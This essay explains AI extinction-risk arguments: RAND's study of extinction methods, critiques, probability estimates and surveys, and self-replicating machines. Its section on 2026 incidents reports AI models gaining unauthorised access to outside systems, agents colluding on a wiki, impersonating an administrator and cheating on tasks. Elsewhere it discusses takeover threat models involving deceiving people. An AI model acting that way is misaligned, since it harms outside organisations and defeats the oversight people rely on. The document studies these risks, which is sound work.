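| Method | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way found | Too many people would survive |
| Engineered pathogens | Not ruled out, but not shown to be likely | Isolated communities |
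| Very strong greenhouse gases | Yes, in principle | Making enough of them unnoticed |

The team considered three ways an AI could cause a nuclear launch. Governments could build it into their launch decisions, it could deceive the people with authority to launch, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. They thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. This agrees with the research on soot and famine.

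The pathogen case was harder to settle. Natural plagues have never come close to wiping out humanity. The team thought engineered pathogens could be much deadlier, but expected communities to isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. The AI would then need capable robots or human helpers to find and kill the survivors.

Ordinary climate change failed the test because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify its hypothesis. The report also said it was unclear how AI would help cause it. The gases would require industrial-scale chemical production, hidden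 from international monitoring. The warming would also take time, so people could notice it and close the factories, unless they had already lost control of them.

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't detect it in time
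- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

According to the team, an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, but they thought someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

AI systems need people to maintain them, which is a strong protection at present. An AI that killed most people today would soon lose the electricity it runs on, and nobody would be left to repair its data centres. But this protection would disappear if robots could run power stations and make computer chips.

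The claim that a system would need the objective of causing extinction is less convincing. Vermeer says that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident, and that seems right. But a system that gradually took over the world's farmland for its own use could kill everyone without aiming to. RAND didn't study that route, and showing that three methods are difficult is weak evidence that others are too. RAND also notes that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

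Vermeer's summary, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, describes the obstacles fairly but makes the hypothesis seem better supported than it was. The nuclear case was consistent with the hypothesis, the pathogen case was inconclusive, and the greenhouse gas case may have disproved it.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on threats to humanity, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had looked for ways to kill everyone directly, whereas those who seize power seldom need to kill many people. The Netherlands, with a population of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about 0.01% of the population, and the same share of today's world population would be about a million people.

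The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. It could hire people, deceive them, or order some of them to kill others. A commenter defending the reply added that the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

This weakens RAND's case considerably. An AI that already governed the world would control the factories and wouldn't need to hide them. It could wait until robots could replace its human maintainers. Isolated communities would be much less of an obstacle to an attacker with centuries to look for them. Of RAND's four requirements, only the objective would still be missing, since controlling the world wouldn't in itself be a reason to kill everyone.

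But the reply only moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. The Dutch surrendered to a state that already had an army, an air force and officials who could run an occupied country. An AI would have to obtain the equivalent while people could still cut off its power. Germany also lost control of the Netherlands five years later, so a quick surrender doesn't show that control would last. One commenter complained that the Observatory never described a concrete strategy. The discussion also covered whether the Observatory had changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods of extinction.

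The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and hard to prove or disprove by calculation. Because the scenario relies on unlimited time, it matters more for estimates of existential catastrophe this century than for estimates of extinction by 2100, as does a collapse without recovery.

### What current systems can do

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems weren't capable of causing a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios writes that they would have to get much better at planning independently over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

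Long-term autonomy has advanced the most visibly. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) could recreate complex computer programs without seeing the original code, which would take people weeks.

That month METR also tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it reported that the model solved some tasks no public model had solved. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, although the tasks were too few and too easy to show the limits of its abilities.

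The measurements haven't kept up since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. A judgement that today's systems are too weak to take control may therefore be out of date within months.

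### What current systems have done

In 2026 AI systems repeatedly acted outside the limits people had set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious.

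The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a similar test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic's general-release models carry, so the result shows how the model could behave under those conditions but not how often customers would see such behaviour.

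In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor security. It also identified two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to work together on tasks, and impersonated an administrator.

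Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software. The objection has some force, since these agents were mostly trying to complete tasks that people had given them, and some had reason to think they were in a simulation. Nobody has shown that they had a lasting aim to survive or gain power. But the argument for loss of control depends on systems ignoring limits when doing so helps them finish a task, not on human-like motives, and the incidents are direct evidence of such behavior.

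There is less evidence about the next step, gaining resources and resisting shutdown. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarizes the report, the main finding was that agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies or agents running outside the company's control, but could not have made them hard to stop. Starting such a deployment is far short of taking over the world, but a year earlier the question of whether agents could do it would have been mostly hypothetical.

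In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) noted. These ratings cover catastrophic harm in general, not only extinction.

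In October, METR reviewed the August rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

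If current models are safe because they are weak, they may not stay safe as they improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from July's models to be low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Tests of the models' intentions are less informative than tests of their abilities, because a model that scores well on an alignment test may only have learned to pass it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that the company may underestimate how often models recognise tests and how strong their hidden abilities are. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

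### Where sceptics think the chain breaks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep growing indefinitely. But in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they deny that more capable systems must gain more power, meaning the ability to change the world around them. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it will gain this power and therefore try to give it good goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would keep it from gaining the power.

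Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods from ordinary engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every action, because that would lose most of the benefit of automation and the person would end up approving actions without checking them.

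Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give a badly misaligned system much responsibility. In one thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" would first have to show that it didn't steal them or ignore traffic laws. If it failed, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception during testing as an engineering problem, which developers can study by examining a model's internals and by using other AI systems to detect it.

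They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, one of RAND's four requirements would be hard to meet. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that events have already disproved some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will.

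The incidents of 2026 support parts of both positions. Testing revealed several of them, and Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their training to improve safety. This resembles the correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a configuration error removed the barrier between the models and the internet, and Anthropic did not discover one January incident until August. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if people notice failures quickly and apply the controls properly. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, although armed forces may have strong reasons to give AI systems power before anyone has tested them thoroughly.

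*Why They Disagree* (2025) collects other reasons for optimism from public debates about AI risk. Some speakers trust kill switches, and others expect defensive AI systems to be at least as smart as any attacker. Rival systems could check one another, but only if some of them reliably side with people. OpenAI's agents cooperated to get around limits, so having many systems isn't enough. Others argue that a superintelligence would be too different from people to fight over human concerns. That might remove a motive for attacking people, but an indifferent system could still take what people need to live.

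### The case that almost nothing would stop it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly cause human extinction. They don't say that present models could kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food. The descendants of those people invented sweeteners that taste of sugar but contain almost no energy. Training an AI to be helpful could similarly give it preferences that produce helpful behaviour during training but very different behaviour once it has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares think hardly any of the possible results would include keeping people alive, because people would rarely be the most efficient means to the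 system's goals.

They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win, just as someone playing a top chess program can predict the result but not the program's moves. They do describe possible ways people could die. In one, machines multiply until their waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable, and human extinction is a side effect. The AI wouldn't need the objective of causing extinction that RAND describes, and people couldn't survive by retreating to islands or mountains. But it would need enough power to rebuild the planet's industry, which is far beyond anything current systems have shown.

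The comparison with evolution is also less one-sided than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. People invented artificial sweeteners, but most still eat nourishing food and care for their children. Imperfect training can leave much of the original aim intact, and an AI would need to keep very little of it to leave a few thousand people alive. They would answer that a superintelligence would have far more ways to satisfy its goals without people than humans have had to escape evolution's aims. Nobody has a system on which to test either claim, so the evidence doesn't justify near certainty.

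They also think people would get only one attempt. Engineers can learn from failures in weak systems, but the first system able to defeat humanity would leave no chance to correct a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those earlier failures to teach people how to control later systems. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien instead stress that OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that the public learned the full extent only months later. The agents didn't keep control of those resources, but both sides would expect that from systems still too weak to defeat humanity.

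## How are probabilities of extinction from AI reached, and why do they differ so much?

The argument that humans could lose control of AI is a chain of claims, so some people estimate the probability of each claim and multiply the results. Others ask AI researchers for a probability, look for comparable events in the past, or state their own best guess. The estimates range from 0.00002% to 99.9%, though they don't all describe the same outcome or period.

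### Multiplying the steps

The best-known calculation comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith first released in 2021. The calculation concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power (such as hacking, science and persuasion), make plans, and understand what more power would let them do. Each percentage is the probability of a step if all the earlier steps have come true. The last two columns are invented variations.

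| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | A bit lower | A bit higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 50% | 75% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 30% | 55% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 50% | 75% |
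| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 55% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 90% | 98% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | | **1.4%** | **15%** |

Every figure in the last two columns is within 15 percentage points of Carlsmith's, yet the products differ more than tenfold. Two people could therefore roughly agree on every step and still seem to disagree widely about the overall probability. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave about 1% and 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

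His figures aren't higher because he has doubts about each step. Specialised systems that don't plan might do most of the useful work. Testing should expose many dangerous systems, and training against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings. Even $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of the whole world.

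Carlsmith treated 5% as a lower bound because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps, for example if somebody released a dangerous system by accident. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. He had already considered raising the probability of the fifth step, since systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to go further.

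### Do long chains push the answer down?

Nate Soares objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that this method tends to give low answers whatever the subject, because people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each step about 50%, six steps produce about 1 in 64 (1.6%) and three steps about 1 in 8 (12.5%).

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI. Each of four failures has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Each failure has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four chances gives 6%. But the chance that all four happen is 33%, because the first failure is strong evidence that the world is careless, which makes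 the others likely. Anyone using Carlsmith's method should raise the later probabilities to allow for this, but may not raise them enough.

Soares pointed out that splitting *survival* into required conditions has the opposite effect. If survival requires twenty years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%), humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three.

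His broader defence was that some conclusions require several separate things to happen. For example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is unlikely however briefly someone describes it. In comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how much it requires. He also tried a three-step version and again got about 5%, though he was already used to the longer one.

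The number of steps alone is a poor guide to the overall probability. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* observes that ten steps with a 99% chance each still have a product of about 90%. It is more useful to argue about the probability of each step.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is real. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate Carlsmith's six steps, and he reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Multiplying their median answers gives 0.2%, but their median for the whole chain was 1%. Part of that gap may come from the arithmetic, since multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the forecasters' individual products.

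### Asking AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They did so in late 2023, and gave different random groups one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
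|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Across these questions and a fourth about the long-run effects of advanced AI, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

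The third question describes a special case of the first, so its probability can't be higher, but its median answer was twice as high. Respondents may have given higher answers because naming a cause made the danger easier to picture. However, the means differ much less, and many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Under either explanation, the survey is too imprecise to distinguish a probability of 5% from one of 10%.

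Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their date for the same chance with every occupation was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues note that answers to many of their questions varied so widely that few respondents can have been close to the truth. The risk estimates also seem oddly unrelated to how soon respondents expect advanced AI. Between a similar survey in 2022 and this one, the forecast date for machines having a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the median risk estimates stayed at 5% and 10%.

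Newer evidence is more limited. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the apparent rise in support for a slowdown may not be real. Researchers could also want a slowdown because they worry about unemployment or propaganda, without expecting AI to kill anyone.

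*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a more recent probability from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. In March 2026 its users' average was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI contributed about 3 percentage points of this, which matches the median of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

### Looking for comparable events

Good forecasters often start with a base rate and then adjust it. Superhuman AI has no base rate of its own, so *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, looks at things it might resemble. The table gives his weighted average for each comparison over fifty years.

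| Superhuman AI compared with | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| A new species much more intelligent than the others | 6.7% |
| An invention that looked threatening | 3.9% |
| A product with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Today's AI incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% |

The comparison with species depends on which species are counted, and Freitas-Groff included three versions. About half of all large animal species died out after humans reached them, so if humans are the only relevant case, the chance that an intelligent newcomer wipes out another species is about 50%. The other seven species of great ape seem to have driven nothing to extinction, so the average across all eight is about 6%. The average across all 450 or so primate species is 0.1%.

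For inventions, he used a variant of Laplace's rule. If n inventions have looked threatening and none has killed everyone, the chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 4.5% if ten past inventions "looked threatening" and 0.6% if eighty did. None of them caused extinction, so the number of inventions counted determines the estimate, and nobody has an objective list.

The kind of average used matters even more. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, almost all of it from the larger number. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Freitas-Groff calculated both for all his fifty-year comparisons together and got an ordinary average of 3.8% and a geometric mean of 0.03%, a more than hundredfold difference.

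He concluded that reasonable starting points for the probability of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His range for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control was 5–60%. Based on these comparisons, AI is much more likely to take control of a large share of those resources than to cause human extinction.

The psychologist David Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, thinks no comparison is close enough, so both sides rely on loose analogies. Freitas-Groff expected each side to pick the comparison it liked, but he still found the exercise useful because it shows which analogy a person has to accept to reach a given estimate. Most of the high estimates depend on AI treating people as people have treated other animals. The track record of other feared disasters gives them almost no support.

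### Personal estimates

In September 2026 several people who work on AI safety publicly estimated the chance of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it at more than 10% over the next decade, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

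Their warnings came amid concern that companies were rushing to build AI that improves itself. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). These people know the newest systems better than almost anyone, but "at least 10%" is only a lower bound, so someone who privately thinks 11% could say it as truthfully as someone who thinks 60%.

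A ten-year figure also doesn't convert directly into one for the century, because the risk may change over time. Much of the danger may come in the years when AI first overtakes people, and the risk could fall sharply if humanity survives them. Hubinger's 10% over ten years would imply a 54% chance of extinction by 2100 only if the rate stayed constant.

Lists of personal estimates make the disagreement look more exact than it is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, 20% for the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives 0% for Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer. For Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% and *The Economics of p(doom)* gives about 50%. Since the figures for one person can vary this much between lists, small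 differences between people on the same list mean very little.

### How soon the systems arrive

Every estimate of the risk from AI by a given date depends partly on how fast the forecaster expects AI to progress, because a system can't kill anyone before it is built. These expectations matter most when the date is near. Suppose two people both think that superhuman AI, once built, has a 15% chance of killing everyone fairly quickly. One thinks there is a 90% chance it will be built within ten years, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. Their estimates of the risk for the decade are 13.5% and 1.5%, although they agree about how dangerous the AI would be.

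Those expectations have recently changed a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a similar but stricter milestone a 10% chance of being reached by 2027.

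For longer deadlines, timelines explain less of the difference between estimates than people often assume. If Carlsmith's first step were certain, his 5% estimate would rise to 8%. If the second were certain too, it would rise to 10%. A different arrival date could raise it further only by changing the probabilities of the later steps.

Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if such systems came after 2070, because researchers would have longer to learn how to control them. Someone who has moved the date from 2060 to 2028 therefore has a reason to raise the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth steps as well.

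### What happens after the first failure

Several people have given their own probabilities for the steps in Carlsmith's argument, so readers can see where they disagree. The forecaster Eli Lifland did this in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 80% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
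| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safety is much harder | 58% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 5% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. That is a catastrophe | 40% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **0.2%** | **5%** | **30%** | **69%** |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, including how hard it is to make AI safe. They expected dangerous systems but thought people would usually contain them. The largest reason for their lower total is their figure for the fifth step, which is an eighth of his.

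The philosopher David Thorstad's low estimate depends more on doubt about the third step. He gave that step a 0.1% chance and the fifth 0.5%, which helped bring his total down to 0.00002%. Although he and the superforecasters are both sceptical, evidence that AI is hard to control should raise his estimate much more than theirs.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether a disaster would prompt people to act on the risk from AI. Soares thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would need to be only a little more capable to kill everyone, so AI systems may reach that point before any warning comes. He also expects people to make little use of a warning if they get one. His example is COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars but did not lead governments to ban the riskiest research on viruses.

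Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the public reaction against nuclear power after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If a rogue system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb data centres. Soares agreed that a disaster on that scale might be enough to provoke such a reaction, but doubted that the deaths would stop at 50 million.

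Lifland thinks the probabilities of Carlsmith's steps should be higher because many companies and governments are involved in building AI. The steps lead readers to imagine one dangerous system and ask whether it would win. Lifland would ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which *nobody* releases such a system, which is much harder to achieve with so many developers.

Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. He found few of their written arguments persuasive, and their track record is mostly on short-range questions. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. But he accepted that the superforecasters' answers were some evidence against his view, since he would have become more confident if they had agreed with him.

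### Extinction or loss of power

None of the products above is a probability of extinction. Carlsmith's fifth step is humanity's loss of power, which people could survive. To get a probability of extinction, we have to multiply the 5% by the chance that everyone dies once humanity has lost control. Someone who puts that chance at 50% gets 2.5%, and someone who puts it at 10% gets 0.5%.

One person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46%, which comes from a 2023 post where he estimated the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die in those ten years at 20%. His figure for extinction would have to be lower still, since extinction requires everyone to die.

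Values also affect the estimates. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Some of them may have thought that AI systems could run the world well. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, on which he gives little weight to a good forecasting record.

### Who chooses to answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took their survey. If 40% of those who replied gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, but only 20% of the others would have, the true share among all the researchers would be 23%. The survey could instead understate the share, if worried researchers were tired of such surveys or too busy to answer. Grace and colleagues did find that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers.

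*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows an extreme case of self-selection. People attending an event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. AI's progress since the 2023 survey and the new question's reference to "unimpeded" development may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are also likely to be worried about it.

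The people who produce estimates are also a selected group. Carlsmith wrote that most of the people he discussed the subject with, many of them friends and colleagues, were involved because it worried them. He tried to correct for this but had no good way of knowing how large the correction should be.

Experts who don't work on safety may be less worried partly because they don't know the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any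 goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

Field suggests that better knowledge of these ideas would change minds. It might, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about them, and some who have read them remain unconvinced. The sample was also small, only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

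### What sceptics and worriers still disagree about

Ignorance does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement, because people can discuss the question at length and still differ widely. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for a long and careful discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that afterwards the concerned group gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%.

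The two groups worked together to find out why they disagreed. By the end they understood each other's arguments, but neither had changed its estimate much. They also had fairly similar expectations for the next few years, so the disagreement wasn't mainly about what AI would do by 2030.

The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI could do harm, but they expected the most serious changes to come slowly, which would leave people time to respond.

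The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. METR's early 2026 findings on rogue deployments only partly meet those criteria, because the agents couldn't have made the deployments hard to stop.

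## Are self-replicating machines too speculative to estimate?

Self-replicating machines can be software or hardware, and there is far more evidence about the software. The specialists and sceptics who debated AI risk in 2023 thought that AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown would be an important warning sign. Researchers have since shown that AI models can copy themselves. Nobody has built a physical machine that makes working copies of itself from whatever materials it finds.

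### From von Neumann to Drexler

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. Taylor and Dorin, in their history of the subject, date his theory to 1948. A machine that builds copies of itself needs a description of itself, and each copy needs the description too. If the description had to contain a full description of itself, it would never end. Von Neumann solved this by using one description twice. The machine first follows it to build the offspring, then duplicates it without interpreting it and puts the duplicate inside the offspring. Cells use DNA in much the same way.

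Von Neumann also imagined a physical version that would assemble copies of itself from spare parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes an estimate that the machine's body would need at least 32,000 parts, including vacuum tubes, motors and pencils. Half a century after von Neumann, Hall still knew of no detailed design that was mechanically realistic (*Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*).

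In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed building such machines out of molecules. Each would have a simple computer, a tape of instructions and tiny arms that put groups of atoms in place. He estimated that these parts would take fewer than 150 million atoms but assumed a billion to be safe. An arm that placed a million atoms a second would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

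Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds. If only the first machine made copies, there would be 36 new machines after ten hours. If every copy also made copies, the number would double 36 times:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736

That is about 69 billion machines, still far too light to notice. Drexler calculated that they would weigh a ton in less than a day. If they were mostly carbon, after about 29 hours they would contain as much of it as all life on Earth.

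Some bacteria also divide every 15 to 20 minutes, so the speed Drexler described isn't absurd. But lack of food, unsuitable temperatures and predators have kept bacteria from consuming the planet for billions of years. Drexler feared that machines could be tougher and able to use a wider range of materials. He warned that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", and the scenario of runaway replication became known as "grey goo".

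### What exponential growth leaves out

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast self-replicating machines could consume all living matter. He assumed a machine of about 70 million atoms that copied itself in 100 seconds. With nothing to slow them down, the machine and its copies would finish in about two hours.

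Self-replicating machines that drifted on the wind from one place would need more than three weeks to reach the other side of the world, although an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in thousands of places. They would also run short of materials. The designs Freitas examined were 4–8% sulphur by weight, but the human body is only about 0.2% sulphur. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, stretching a two-hour copying time to about three and a half days.

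Energy would also limit the machines. Ordinary rock contains too little usable energy to power them, so they couldn't consume the planet itself. Living matter contains much more, but still less than the diamond-like material the machines would be made of, so they might be unable to convert all of it.

Copying errors and wear would also limit growth. If only half of all copies worked, the population would grow by half in each period instead of doubling, and after ten hours there would be about 2 million machines instead of 69 billion. Freitas and Merkle also expect a replicator to wear out or be damaged after some number of copies. If machines made, on average, fewer than one working copy before breaking down, their numbers would shrink.

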